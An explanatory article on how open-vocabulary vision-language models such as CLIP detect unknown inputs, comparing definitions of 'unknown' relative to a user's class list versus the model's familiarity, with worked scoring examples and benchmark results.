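# What counts as an unknown input when the label set is a user-chosen text vocabulary

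## How a model classifies images against a list of names

Image classification is the task of assigning a picture to one of several classes, such as "dog" or "cat". For a long time, engineers chose the classes before training and trained a network on labelled pictures of each, so the classifier could answer only with those classes. A vision-language model (VLM), which learns from images paired with text, doesn't have this limit. The user types a list of class names at test time, and the model compares the picture with each name. Such a system is called open-vocabulary because it accepts any names without retraining.

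The vocabulary is the list of class names that the user types. A class is listed if its name is on the list and unlisted otherwise, and an unknown input is one that belongs to no listed class. If the vocabulary is "dog" and "cat", a photo of a wolf is an unknown input. Much of the research on such inputs calls the inputs that a system should accept in-distribution (ID) and those it should reject out-of-distribution (OOD), although authors differ on what the "distribution" is.

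### Comparing a picture with a name

The best-known model of this kind is CLIP, which Radford, Kim and colleagues introduced in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021). It has two neural networks, an image encoder for pictures and a text encoder for phrases. Each turns its input into an embedding, a list of several hundred numbers that represents a direction in a space with that many dimensions. Both encoders produce embeddings of the same length, so a program can compare a picture with a phrase by computing their cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between the two directions. The similarity is 1 when the directions are the same and 0 when they are at right angles.

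The two encoders must learn to place matching pictures and phrases close together. Radford and colleagues collected 400 million images with accompanying text from the internet and trained the encoders on batches of 32,768 pairs, without anyone sorting the images into classes. Each training step adjusted both encoders to move each picture closer to its own text and further from the other texts in the batch.

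After training, the same model can be used to classify images. The user puts each class name into a template such as "A photo of a dog", the text encoder embeds each phrase, and the program returns the name whose phrase embedding has the highest cosine similarity to the image embedding. On ImageNet, a standard benchmark with 1,000 classes, the best CLIP model of 2021 classified 76.2% of the images correctly without training on any of the benchmark's 1.28 million labelled examples.

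The model chooses the name most similar to the image, even when that similarity is low. It therefore gives every picture a name from the list, including pictures that have nothing to do with the list. *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Vision-Language Representations* (Ming, Cai and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a photo of a tree that is classified as a bird. The system needs a further rule to return "none of these".

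### The open-set problem, before and after text

The need for such a rule predates CLIP. In *Toward Open Set Recognition* (2013), Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues pointed out that almost all visual recognition experiments were closed-set, meaning that every class in the test also appeared in training. Outside the laboratory, a classifier also receives inputs of kinds that its makers never collected examples of. In their open-set problem, known classes have examples in the training data, and unknown classes "appear only in testing". A classifier must then be able to reject an input as well as return the most likely class.

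Scheirer and colleagues give the example of a classifier that learns "dog" from pictures of dogs, with frogs and birds as counterexamples. A support vector machine, the standard method of the day, draws a boundary between the dogs and the rest and labels everything on the dogs' side "dog", no matter how far it lies from any dog in the training set. A raccoon, absent from training, can easily land on that side. Scheirer and colleagues measure this danger as open space risk, the fraction of the region labeled "dog" that lies far from the training examples. A good open-set classifier keeps this fraction low while still getting its training examples right.

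Both parts of this definition depend on a finite, labelled training set, which determines the known classes and provides the examples from which "far" is measured. Someone who types "dog" and "cat" into a CLIP-based system has no such set. CLIP was trained on captions that mention a very wide range of things, surely including wolves and raccoons, but nobody divided those things into known classes and everything else.

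*Open-Set Recognition in the Age of Vision-Language Models* (Miller, Sünderhauf and colleagues, 2024) argues that vision-language models still make a closed-set assumption, now through the finite list of names rather than the finite training set. Picking the closest name presupposes that the right name is on the list. On this view, an input is unknown if its correct name is missing from the list, regardless of what was in the training data.

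### A score and a threshold

The usual remedy is to score each picture and reject any that scores below a threshold. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) did this for ordinary classifiers in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, using the probability of the top class as the score. Ming and colleagues adapted the idea to typed names and called the result maximum concept matching (MCM).

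Suppose the vocabulary has n names, and let s₁ to sₙ be the cosine similarities between the picture and each of them. Then

MCM = the largest, over all names i, of exp(sᵢ/τ) / [exp(s₁/τ) + … + exp(sₙ/τ)]

The fraction is the softmax function, which converts the similarities into positive shares that add up to 1, and MCM is the largest share. A small temperature τ increases the differences between similarities before this conversion, and a large τ reduces them. If MCM reaches the threshold, the system accepts the picture and returns the closest name; otherwise it rejects the picture as unknown. *Recent Advances in Out-of-Distribution Detection with CLIP-Like Models* (2025), a survey, describes this sequence as the general pipeline for such models.

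The choice of temperature greatly affects the softmax scores. Ordinary CLIP classification, as described in *Enabling Calibration In The Zero-Shot Inference of Large Vision-Language Models* (2023), multiplies each similarity by 100 before applying softmax, which is equivalent to using a temperature of 0.01. Ming and colleagues use a temperature of 1 for most of their experiments.

In an invented example, a user's vocabulary is "dog" and "cat", and the picture is of a wolf. The picture's similarity is 0.26 to "dog" and 0.21 to "cat".

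- At temperature 0.01 the gap of 0.05 becomes a gap of 5. Since exp(5) is about 148, the share of "dog" is 148/149, or about 0.99.
- At temperature 1 the gap stays at 0.05. Since exp(0.05) is about 1.05, the share of "dog" is 1.05/2.05, or about 0.51.

It is tempting to read the first figure as near-certainty that the animal is a dog and the second as a coin toss. Neither reading is right, and from neither number can the user learn whether the animal is a dog. Softmax divides a total of 1 between "dog" and "cat" and sets nothing aside for "something else". The 0.99 reflects how far "dog" is ahead of "cat" on a stretched scale, and the 0.51 reflects the same lead on an unstretched one. With only two names, in fact, the temperature cannot even change the order in which pictures rank. Any threshold at one temperature has an exact equivalent at the other. (With three or more names the order can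 change, because at a low temperature the runner-up matters most and at a high one all the names count.)

At temperature 1, the range of possible scores is also very narrow. Ming and colleagues observe that CLIP's similarities nearly always lie between 0.1 and 0.3. For a vocabulary of 100 names, MCM therefore ranges only from 0.010 to roughly 0.012. In one of their tests, the threshold between accepting and rejecting an image was about 0.011, although a score that low looks like very low confidence.

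### What the score leaves out

Suppose a second picture has similarities of 0.16 and 0.11 to the same two names. It fits both names much worse than the wolf does, but its MCM score is identical at every temperature, because the same amount added to or subtracted from every similarity cancels out of the fraction.

De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2026), in *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus*, prove this property and show what remains. When the temperature is large compared with the spread of the similarities, MCM is approximately

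1/n + (highest similarity − average similarity) / (n × τ)

For the wolf, the average is 0.235, so the formula gives 0.5 + 0.025/2 = 0.5125, which matches the direct calculation. They call the highest similarity "level" and the difference between it and the average similarity "sharpness". MCM at temperature 1 in effect measures only sharpness.

Whether that is a defect depends on the task. With the 1,000 ImageNet names, Ming and colleagues found that using the raw highest similarity as the score accepted 69% of unknown images on average, compared with 43% for MCM, when both accepted 95% of the images of listed classes. De la Jara and colleagues found the opposite for a vocabulary of 200 bird species, where MCM accepted 23% of unknown images and the raw similarity accepted 2%. A photo of a bird resembles many bird names at once, so its similarities are high but no single name stands out. Their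 unknown images came from a general pool that nobody had checked for listed species, so the exact figures deserve some caution, but the gap is wide.

### AUROC and FPR95

The percentages above are values of FPR95, one of two measures that nearly every paper on the subject reports. Both use a test collection in which the experimenters already know which images belong to listed classes.

AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen known image scores higher than a randomly chosen unknown one, as DeVries and Taylor (2018), in *Learning Confidence for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Neural Networks*, explain it. Take three known images with scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two unknown images with scores of 0.6 and 0.2. They form six pairs, the known image scores higher in five of them, and the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. (The name is short for "area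 under the receiver operating characteristic curve", which is a plot of the share of known images accepted against the share of unknown images accepted as the threshold moves.)

FPR95, short for "false positive rate at 95% true positive rate", is the share of unknown images that the system accepts when experimenters set its threshold to accept 95% of the known images. "Positive" here means "belongs to a listed class", so a false positive is an unknown image that the system accepts. A lower FPR95 is better.

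A system can have a good AUROC and a poor FPR95. With the ImageNet names and a mid-sized CLIP model, Ming and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.908 and an FPR95 of 42.7% for MCM. A known image outscores an unknown one in about nine pairs out of ten, but a threshold that rejects only 5% of the known images accepts more than two fifths of the unknown ones. The results also depend heavily on the choice of unknown images. De la Jara and colleagues used the same names and the same size of CLIP model with a newer collection, which includes unknown classes closer to the listed ones, and report an AUROC of 0.819 and an FPR95 of 60.0%. Differences between papers' figures may therefore come only from the test images.

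Ming and colleagues also ran a test closer to the wolf example. They used ten ImageNet classes, including dogs, as the vocabulary and took unknown images from twenty similar classes, such as wolves. The average FPR95 across the twenty classes was 5.0%. This doesn't give the error rate for wolves, but it shows that images from a class closely related to a listed one can be detected as unknown.

Neither measure depends on how common unknown inputs are, which can matter most to a user. At an FPR95 of 42.7%, a model given 1,000 known and 1,000 unknown images correctly accepts 950 and wrongly accepts 427, so almost a third of the accepted images belong to no listed class. With only 100 unknown images, that share drops to about 4%. Miller and colleagues therefore prefer precision, the proportion of accepted answers that are correct, because it depends on the mix of known and unknown images.

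### Where the threshold comes from

Researchers describe MCM and similar methods as "zero-shot". *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era* (Miyai, Yang and colleagues, 2024) defines the term as working without any images of the listed classes. The score fits this definition, since computing it takes only the names and the trained model. Accepting or rejecting an image also requires a threshold. Ming and colleagues choose theirs so that a high fraction of listed-class images, for example 95%, score above it, which means they need images of the listed classes to set it.

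Benchmark studies compute FPR95 using a threshold set on the test images themselves. A deployed system cannot do this, so for the deployment version of their method, De la Jara and colleagues set the threshold on 1,000 separate images of listed classes.

Whether the system accepts a picture can depend on the choice of reference images. The wolf picture scored 0.5125 at temperature 1. Suppose one user calibrates on cluttered snapshots of dogs and cats, 95% of which score above 0.510, and another on clean portraits, 95% of which score above 0.514. The first system accepts the wolf as a dog and the second rejects it, although the model, vocabulary and picture are the same.

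Other ways of setting a threshold mostly change which images it is based on. *What Remains OOD?* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compares 37 models whose raw similarities are on different scales, so no common cut-off would be fair. It uses 2,000 reference images from four standard collections, including handwritten digits and pets, as background, and sets each model's threshold so that only about 5% of such images would score above it for any phrase on the list. This controls false acceptances directly, but only for images like those in the reference pool. *TTL* (2026) uses the incoming test images instead. Their scores tend to form two humps, and the method places the threshold so that the scores on each side of it vary as little as possible. This assumes the batch has enough known and unknown images for two humps to appear.

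*LLM meets Vision-Language Models for Zero-Shot One-Class Classification* (2024) found that most work on rejecting unknown inputs assumes validation images are available and leaves the threshold unspecified. It names only two zero-shot methods that don't need these images. Both use negative labels, which are extra names or embeddings that an unknown input can match instead.

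## Unknown to the list and unfamiliar to the model

To tell whether a threshold handles a picture correctly, we must first decide whether the picture is unknown. Experimenters who work with typed names count a picture as unknown if its class is not on the list. It is equally natural to call something unknown if one has never come across it, and Scheirer and colleagues meant something close to this when they defined unknown classes as those absent from training. Both definitions pick out the same pictures for a classifier trained on its own fixed set of classes. They differ for a vision-language model, because the list can leave out a class that the training captions mention a million times or include one that they never mention.

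### How the definition moved from training data to the list

*Zero-Shot Out-of-Distribution Detection Based on the Pre-trained Model CLIP* (Esmaeilpour, Liu and colleagues, 2021) introduced the task of classifying or rejecting images using only the names of the accepted classes. Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan had already used CLIP to detect unknown images, but they also supplied names for the unknown classes, which a real user seldom has.

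The wording still came from the older setting. Esmaeilpour and colleagues call the listed classes "seen" and all others "unseen", although their method does not train on pictures of the listed classes. In their example, the list is airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer and dog, and they describe a picture of a boat as coming from an unseen class. CLIP's training data almost certainly included boats, so "unseen" here can only mean "not on the list".

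Ming and colleagues made this explicit a year later. They define the known classes by the classification task at hand, "instead of the classes used in pre-training", and define OOD relative to those classes. Whether a boat is OOD therefore doesn't depend on whether CLIP's training data included boats.

Miller and colleagues extend the same idea from whole pictures to objects. An open-vocabulary object detector compares each region of a picture with the typed names, so a single photo can contain both known and unknown objects. They test every image twice, once with its class name on the list and once with that name removed. Removing the name changes the image from known to unknown, even though the image and the model stay the same, which shows that the definition depends completely on the list.

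The survey by Miyai and colleagues explicitly departs from an earlier definition of the task as detecting inputs to which a model "cannot or does not want to generalize". That phrase combines a limit of the model ("cannot") with a choice by its makers ("does not want to"). The two matched when makers chose the classes and then trained the model on exactly those. For CLIP, the survey drops "cannot" and defines OOD inputs as those that fit none of the class texts "provided by the user", regardless of the pretraining data or CLIP's own ability to generalize.

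Even the survey still partly treats unknown inputs as those unfamiliar to the model. Its introduction motivates the subject with a self-driving car that must hand control to the driver when it meets objects "not seen during training". Its formula is also looser than the accompanying text, under which detectors should reject only classes outside the list. The formula requires only that the distribution of classes among OOD inputs differ from the distribution among known ones, which can happen when both contain exactly the same classes in different proportions, such as 90% dogs in one and 50% in the other.

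A stricter way to write the definition uses sets. Let V be the vocabulary and C(x) the set of classes to which picture x really belongs. Then

x is unknown relative to V if C(x) and V have no class in common.

This condition does not refer to any model, so replacing CLIP with a better model can change how many unknown pictures a system detects, but not which pictures are unknown.

### Four combinations

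A class can be listed or unlisted, and familiar or unfamiliar to the model, so there are four combinations. The table uses two photos, one of a cat and one of a yellowfin leatherjacket, a fish whose name is missing from some models' training captions.

| | Name on the list | Name not on the list |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar to the model** | A cat, with the list "cat" and "dog" | A cat, with a list of dog breeds |
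| **Unfamiliar to the model** | A yellowfin leatherjacket, with a list of reef fish that includes it | A yellowfin leatherjacket, with a list of dog breeds |

Editing the list can move a photo from one column to the other, but moving it between rows requires a different model or further training of the same one. Both photos in the right-hand column are unknown relative to the list. Someone who uses "unknown" to mean "unfamiliar" would instead apply the word to both photos in the bottom row.

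The line between classes on the list and classes off it is fairly sharp, at least when it is clear what the names cover, but a model's familiarity with a class is a matter of degree. *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (2024) compares how well models handle a concept with how often that concept occurs in their training data, and finds that steady gains in performance accompany exponential growth in the number of examples. If ten times as many examples add a certain number of percentage points, adding the same number again takes a hundred times as many examples as at the start. Anyone who wants a yes-or-no answer about familiarity therefore has to choose a cut-off.

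### Listed classes that the model never learned

A cat photo tested against a list of dog breeds is easy to imagine, but establishing that a listed fish is unfamiliar to the model requires showing that the class is missing from hundreds of millions of captions. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) did this in *Reproducible Vision-Language Models Meet Concepts Out of Pre-Training* using OpenCLIP, a reproduction of CLIP trained on LAION-400M, a public collection of captioned images.

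They listed the words and phrases in the LAION-400M captions and searched for class names that never occur there. GPT-4 suggested many of the candidates. For plants and animals, they started from the species in iNaturalist, a database of wildlife photos, and checked both the common and the scientific name. For foods, garments and landmarks with names in other languages, they checked both the original name and the English one. The resulting benchmark, LAION-Beyond, covers nine domains and contains 106,052 images of 674 absent classes, along with 51,330 images of 324 classes whose names do occur in the captions. The absent classes include the yellowfin leatherjacket, the fox-colored stingless bee and the Pokémon Chien-Pao.

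Chen and colleagues then gave OpenCLIP the class names in each domain and had it classify the images. Averaged over the nine domains, it correctly named 53.4% of the images from present classes and 18.7% of those from absent classes. For food, the figures were 56.9% and 8.9%. Every image's correct name was on the list, so none of the images was unknown relative to the list, yet the model misnamed most of those from absent classes.

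The model fails mostly at linking names to pictures. To test the image encoder alone, Chen and colleagues grouped the image embeddings by similarity, without names, and measured how well the groups matched the true classes. The match was 68.2% for present classes and 63.1% for absent ones, a much smaller gap than the one in naming. So the image encoder separates unfamiliar classes nearly as well as familiar ones, but the text encoder has not learned which name goes with which group.

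A repair experiment supports the same conclusion. The researchers froze both encoders and adjusted only the numbers that represent the absent names in the text encoder's input, using four captioned images per class. Accuracy rose from 18.7% to 77.7% on the absent classes and stayed at 53.4% on the present classes, whose name representations were unchanged.

There are twice as many absent classes as present ones, and a longer list makes naming harder. The gap narrowed when Chen and colleagues adjusted for the number of classes. The check also covers only names, so a photo of a yellowfin leatherjacket captioned "tropical fish" could be in the training data undetected. Many of the absent names combine common words, which may be why 18.7% is well above the rate expected from guessing, which is little more than 1% with an average of about 75 absent classes per domain.

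The oddest result comes from a larger collection, LAION-5B. When the researchers kept only the classes whose names were absent even from its captions, models did better on the absent classes than on the present ones. Chen and colleagues conclude that more data doesn't reliably solve the problem. The reversal also suggests that a name's absence from the captions is only a rough guide to what a model will fail to recognise. The experiment establishes that listed classes can be very unfamiliar to a model, but it doesn't show how to tell from the training data alone which ones will be.

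### The argument for going by the list

Ming, Miyai and their colleagues give their reasons in passing and don't set them out as an argument. Put together, they come to this:

1. The user defines the task by typing the list.
2. Nobody can enumerate what a model encountered in training on web-scale data.
3. The same model serves many lists, and the right verdict on a picture differs between them.

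Therefore "unknown" should describe how a picture stands to a list, and what the model learned should not enter into it.

It is hard to dispute that the user defines the task, but a list can be a poor record of what its author wanted. Suppose a worker at an animal shelter types the names of 100 dog breeds and forgets "mixed breed". Most of the dogs in the shelter may then be unknown inputs, and a system that rejects them is working correctly. This seems acceptable because the rejections would quickly show the worker what was missing, whereas a system that assigned every mixed-breed dog to a listed breed would hide the mistake.

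The point about enumeration is weaker than it looks, because it concerns what people can check, and a property can matter even when it is hard to check. It is also only partly true, because Chen and colleagues did search the captions of a very large collection, though only for names. The training data for most leading models are secret, so nobody outside the company can do even that. But a researcher can still measure a model's familiarity with a class by testing whether it recognises pictures of that class.

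Whether an input is unknown depends partly on the list, because one model can serve many lists. Ming and colleagues ran the same CLIP model, without further training, on lists of bird species, cars, foods, pets and several selections from ImageNet. The average FPR95 ranged from 0.08% for cars to 32.6% for a list of 100 ImageNet classes. In one test, the unknown images for a ten-class list came from twenty other classes, including wolves. In another, those twenty classes were the list, so the system should accept the wolf photos it should reject in the first test. If "unknown" depended only on the picture and the model, one of these tests would be scored incorrectly.

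This rules out defining unknown inputs by familiarity alone, but not a mixed definition, on which a picture is unknown if it is unlisted *or* unfamiliar. To argue against the mixed definition, a defender of the list has to appeal to the user's purpose. Someone who typed "yellowfin leatherjacket" wants photos of that fish sorted under that name. If the fish counted as unknown whenever a model failed to recognise it, those failures would no longer count as the model's errors.

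### The case for the model's own limits

Two benchmarks from 2026 nevertheless tie "out-of-distribution" (OOD) to what a model can handle. In *OODBench*, Lin, Bai and colleagues (2026) call category-based definitions "inadequate" for large vision-language models. They argue that these models learn from open-ended web data, so no one can list the training categories and identify a class outside them. They also argue against collecting very rare classes, since a rare class may still have appeared in training and the resulting collection may have little to do with real use. They instead ask whether training has modelled an object well enough *as it appears in a given picture*. They count an object as OOD if it is incidental to the scene, like a bottle at the edge of a street view, or if its unusual form hides the features that normally identify it.

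Lin and colleagues start from nearly the same premise as the defenders of the list, that nobody can enumerate the training data, but reach the opposite conclusion. Their criticism applies to the older definition, which requires knowing the training classes. It is much weaker against the definition by list, because a user's vocabulary is finite and written down, and one can check whether "bottle" is on it without surveying all the categories in the world.

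Lin and colleagues found their OOD cases in four collections of photos of everyday and street scenes, in which people had already labelled the objects. Two models, CLIP and BLIP-2, scored how well each photo matched the name of an object in it. A model flags a pair of photo and name if the score falls below a cut-off, or if another candidate name scores higher than the true one. Pairs that both models flag form the hard set, and pairs that only one flags form the simple set. People inspected samples of the resulting pairs. The published benchmark has about 40,000 pairs, 18,000 of them hard.

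For each pair, a model must answer yes or no to whether the image contains the object, and then to whether the image does *not* contain it, so a model that always answers "yes" scores 50%. Ten models that can answer questions about images scored between 85% and 93% on ordinary pairs and between 58% and 69% on the hard ones. GPT-4o, for example, fell from 92.0% to 65.1%. These models are several generations old, so their scores are weak evidence of how current systems would perform, but the size of the drop shows that the hard pairs are also difficult for models other than the two used to select them.

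The benchmark measures whether a model can find a named object that is present. The user has named each object and the annotators have confirmed its presence, so every object in question is known relative to the list. A system that rejected the bottle as belonging to no listed class would be wrong. Luo and colleagues describe *OODBench* as mainly a test of changed appearance under a fixed set of classes.

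The evidence that these pairs lie outside the training distribution is also partly circular. For models with open data, Lin and colleagues searched the training collections for matching pairs and found an overlap of 5% or less for 49 of 50 models. For closed models, they rely on the drop in accuracy itself, so they infer unfamiliarity from the same failure it is meant to explain. The drop also depends on the wording of the question. When the researchers asked for step-by-step reasoning, Gemini's accuracy on the hard pairs rose from 63.5% to 73.5% with the same pictures.

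Luo and colleagues offer a cleaner version of the idea. They compute the similarity between a picture and its correct name, and count the concept as OOD for a model if the similarity does not exceed a threshold set for that model. The same pair can therefore be OOD for one model and not for another, as a measure of familiarity should allow. On 560 concept phrases, including recent inventions, fictional objects and culturally specific items, 37 models recognised between 1.3% and 79.8% of the images. On a harder subset, the range was 0.5% to 59.6%.

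The harder subset consists of images with a low CLIP similarity to their assigned name, so it was bound to be difficult for CLIP, although the other models also did worse on it. Some of the failures may be mistakes in the labels, because the same filter would tend to keep any image that a web search had returned for the wrong concept. Web images make up 62% of the harder subset, compared with 48% of the full set.

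A model can also classify a picture correctly when the picture's similarity to the right name is low. In Luo and colleagues' test of whether a model recognises a concept, the threshold for one of the CLIP models was 0.295. Suppose a picture has a similarity of 0.25 to its own name and 0.18 to every other name on a user's list. The model would fail the test, but as a classifier it would return the right name.

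These tests of the model's limits still depend on lists of names that somebody has to choose. Lin and colleagues flag a pair when another candidate name outscores the true one, so the result depends on the candidates. Luo and colleagues use thresholds that depend on a fixed set of 553 phrases, and a longer or shorter set could change those thresholds.

### Both definitions on the four cases

The definitions agree on two of the four cases in the table. The cat is known when the list is "cat" and "dog", and the model recognises it easily. The leatherjacket, a fish, is both unknown to a list of dog breeds and unfamiliar to the model, so either definition supports rejecting it. A system can reject it without having learned anything about the fish. It may be enough to have learned what the listed dogs look like, if the photo resembles no breed in particular.

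Familiarity is a poor guide when the photo shows a cat and the list contains only dog breeds. By Luo and colleagues' test, with "cat" as the correct name, the concept should be well within the model's limits. But "cat" isn't on the list, so a system that accepted the photo because cats are familiar would have to return a false answer. Defining unknown inputs by the list correctly makes this photo unknown.

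The advantage is less one-sided when the leatherjacket is on the list of reef fish. The photo is then known relative to the list, and the only correct output is "yellowfin leatherjacket". Yet LAION-Beyond shows that a model may well return some other name for such a photo, and a cautious user might prefer no answer to a wrong one. Some researchers would go further and have systems reject any input they are likely to misclassify. But answering "none of these" would mislead the user into looking for a missing name when the right name is already on the list. The user should instead supply a few labelled pictures of the fish or switch to another model.

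The two definitions therefore concern different practical questions. The list-relative definition is about whether the right name is among those the user typed. This question arises for every incoming picture, and the user can act on it by adding a name or passing the picture to a person. Whether the user can rely on the model for a given class is the model-relative question, and they can mostly settle it before deployment by trying the model on some labelled pictures of each listed class. It makes sense to keep "unknown" for the first question and "unfamiliar" for the second. Otherwise a system that rejects the listed leatherjacket will count as mistaken in one study and correct in another, and their error rates will not be comparable.

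## What a class name covers

Calling a picture unknown when it belongs to no listed class works only if it is clear what each class name covers. A photo of a boat is plainly unknown if the list contains only animals. It is less obvious whether a poodle is unknown when the list includes "dog", or a viola when the list includes "violin".

Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023) faced this problem when they built *ImageNet-OOD*, a collection of pictures that are unknown relative to the 1,000 ImageNet names. Their candidates came from ImageNet-21K, the larger collection that contains those 1,000 classes. Both collections take their classes from WordNet, a database that arranges English nouns in a tree from general to specific. Yang and colleagues applied a series of exclusion rules rather than simply using any class outside the 1,000, and ended with 31,807 images from 637 classes. Each rule addresses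 a different reason why a class name may not be enough to decide whether a picture is unknown.

### Names that are too broad or too narrow

If "dog" is on the list of class names and "poodle" isn't, a photo of a poodle still belongs to a listed class, because a poodle is a dog. However, an earlier benchmark, ImageNet-O, counted pictures of pastry dough as unknown although "dough" is one of the 1,000 names, so it marked systems wrong for correctly calling the pastry dough "dough". Another benchmark made the same mistake with a species of agaric, a mushroom, although "agaric" is on the list.

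Yang and colleagues therefore removed every class that WordNet places below an ImageNet class. In doing so, they concede that checking which words are missing from the list is not enough to identify unlisted classes, because a broader word on the list may already cover a missing one.

The opposite case is a photo labelled only "dog" when the list contains "poodle". The definition still makes every such photo known or unknown, depending on whether the dog is a poodle, but the label is too broad to show which. Someone who can recognise a poodle could tell by looking at the photo, unless it is too blurred. Likewise, when the list contains "ice cream", some pictures labelled "frozen dessert" show ice cream and are known, while others may show sorbet and be unknown. (A caption in the paper mistakenly calls frozen dessert the narrower term.) The second rule removes all classes broader than an ImageNet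 class.

If a user lists only "poodle" and "cat", a system shown a dog whose breed it can't identify has no good answer. "Poodle" would be a guess, and "none of these" would be wrong if the dog is a poodle. "Dog" would be safe, but it isn't on the list.

Both rules rely on WordNet to record which class contains which, and for living things it often doesn't. Cattle are herbivores, but WordNet does not place "cattle" under "herbivore", because it mixes biological groups with everyday ones. Yang and colleagues responded by removing everything under "organism". That is an expensive fix. Dog breeds alone make up more than a tenth of ImageNet, and the finished collection cannot test whether a system tells a listed dog from an unlisted wolf. It also concedes that even a database built to record how nouns relate is an incomplete guide to what they cover. (A further rule excludes "cat" when the listed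 classes are "dog" and "vehicle", on the ground that the classifier may really have learned "animal".)

### Synonyms and words with several senses

ImageNet has separate classes for "laptop" and "notebook" (the computer). In *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset*, Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2024) ran OpenCLIP on the training images labelled "laptop". The model classified 36% as laptops and 45% as notebooks. Most people now use the words interchangeably, so it is hard to call the notebook predictions errors. For the same reason, an image labelled "notebook" should count as known when the vocabulary lists only "laptop". The definition therefore has to treat the vocabulary as a set of classes and the typed words as their labels.

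A model, however, receives only the words. *LexiDet-OVD* (Thakur and Singhal, 2026) measured how much the choice of words affects four families of open-vocabulary object detectors. It separated equivalent names for a class ("bicycle", "bike") from conditional ones ("small bicycle") and broad ones ("vehicle"), because only equivalent names should give the same result. Every test photo contained the named class. The study used average precision, a score out of 100 that is high when a detector finds the named objects and its most confident boxes fit them.

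For each of 30 classes, Thakur and Singhal measured the gap between the best and worst equivalent wording. The average gap was about 5 points for the steadiest detector, OWLv2, and between 23 and 30 points for Grounding DINO, depending on the image collection. Odd phrasing doesn't explain these gaps, because two raters judged 306 of the 313 wordings both natural and equivalent, and dropping the other seven left the ranking of the detectors unchanged.

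In a photo of a person at a food truck, the detector OWL-ViT draws the same box for "human" and "person", but scores it 0.087 for "human" and 0.199 for "person". At a threshold of 0.10, it accepts the box as "person" and rejects it as "human". By the definition, the person is known under either name, so the rejection is a model error.

It isn't always clear which names are equivalent. *SynCLIP* (2026) treats "zebra", "striped horse" and "hippotigris" as synonyms, and reports a substantial loss of accuracy when either of the other two replaces "zebra". But "striped horse" is a description, and a strict reader would say that a zebra is not a horse. Two recent systems built on SAM 3, a model that outlines whatever a phrase names, use a language model to expand each class name into a short list of variants, but they differ in which variants they allow. *CoCo-SAM3* (2026) allows aliases and spelling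 variants but forbids broader and narrower terms, because they may change the boundary of the class. *Taming SAM3 in the Wild* (2026) allows common subtypes. Adding subtypes doesn't widen the class, since anything that belongs to a subtype already belongs to the class. A broader term would widen it, because "vehicle" in place of "bicycle" also includes buses.

The reverse problem occurs when one word names two classes. ImageNet has two classes named "crane", a bird and a machine. If a user types "crane", a photo of a crane on a building site is unknown if they mean the bird and known if they mean the machine, and the word alone doesn't show which they mean. Similarly, "sorrel" is a colour of horse in ImageNet but more often a plant in ordinary use. Kisel and colleagues report that OpenCLIP recognised none of the pictures in that class under the name "sorrel", but 98% under "common sorrel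 horse".

A user can usually clarify an ambiguous class name by adding a word or two. This is harder when people disagree about how much the word covers. In British English, "weasel" means the least weasel and a few other small species, while in American English it can cover the whole family, including minks. A photo of a mink can therefore be a known input for an American user's list and an unknown input for a British user's, even though both lists contain "weasel".

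According to Kisel and colleagues, all the validation images in ImageNet's "canoe" class show kayaks, and ImageNet has no "kayak" class. OpenCLIP labels 48% of them correctly when the class is named "canoe" and 100% when it is named "kayak". These images are all known inputs if a kayak is a kind of canoe, as many people would say. Otherwise they are all unknown, and a perfect system would reject them all and have every rejection scored as an error.

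### Classes that people cannot tell apart

A viola is slightly larger than a violin, and few people can tell them apart in a photo unless the two are side by side. "Violin" is an ImageNet class and "viola" isn't, so a viola is an unknown input. But the people who labelled the pictures could not reliably separate the two, so some pictures labelled "viola" probably show violins.

No rule based on WordNet can detect this, so Yang and colleagues had to inspect images. After the other exclusions, 5,074 candidate classes remained, and checking each against all 1,000 ImageNet classes would have taken over five million comparisons. So they compared only classes that share a direct parent, such as "microwave" and "hot plate", which left 13,831 pairs. This assumes that classes further apart in the tree are rarely confused. The selection took 20 hours, and a final review of individual images took another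 six.

The assumption doesn't always hold, as their own examples show. "Aqualung" and "scuba diver" are far apart in WordNet because one is equipment and the other is a person, but nearly every picture in either class shows a diver wearing an aqualung. Yang and colleagues found this pair later by checking the images most similar to ImageNet's. They grouped it with violin and viola, where only one name is correct but the photo doesn't show which. Both names are correct for the diving photo, so a system that answers "scuba diver" is right whichever class the collector filed the picture under.

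With violins and violas, the definition can make an image known or unknown when no one can tell which from the picture. The rule leaves such classes out. That is sensible in a benchmark, where wrong labels are worse than missing classes, but it doesn't help a user who has to sort photos of string instruments.

Images labeled with a listed class may also not match the class name. Kisel and colleagues had an expert relabel four ImageNet classes from the weasel family. Only 2% of the validation images in the class "black-footed ferret" showed that species, and 80% showed domestic ferrets, which have no class of their own. The domestic ferrets are unknown if the class is called "black-footed ferret", but known under ImageNet's full name for the class, which also includes plain "ferret". In the "mink" class, the expert could not identify the animal in 30% of the images.

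Two older studies found similar problems across the benchmark. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) reports pairs of classes with essentially no difference in meaning or appearance. In *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020), annotators could choose among several labels, and for nearly 40% of the images they chose some other label at least as often as the official one. Many of those images contain several objects, so the official label isn't necessarily wrong, but it is often only one of the classes the image belongs to, and the definition needs all of them.

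### A list made of siblings

A picture can be clearly unknown even when its subject is similar to a class on the list. The ImageNet-X benchmark, from *A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Noda, Miyai and colleagues, 2025), lists "dalmatian" and counts a Great Pyrenees, a large white dog, as unknown.

Noda and colleagues grouped the 1,000 ImageNet classes by their 558 immediate parents in WordNet. They put half of the classes under each parent on the list and left the other half off, balancing the totals at 500 each. The known and unknown images both come from ImageNet, with 25,000 of each.

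The photo of the Great Pyrenees is clearly unknown because the list contains "dalmatian" but neither "Great Pyrenees" nor "dog". The two breeds are siblings in the tree, so neither name covers the other, and no dog is a purebred example of both. People can also tell the breeds apart by sight. Names can therefore be close in meaning without making it unclear whether an input is unknown, as long as they exclude one another. If the user replaced "dalmatian" with "dog", the photo would become known.

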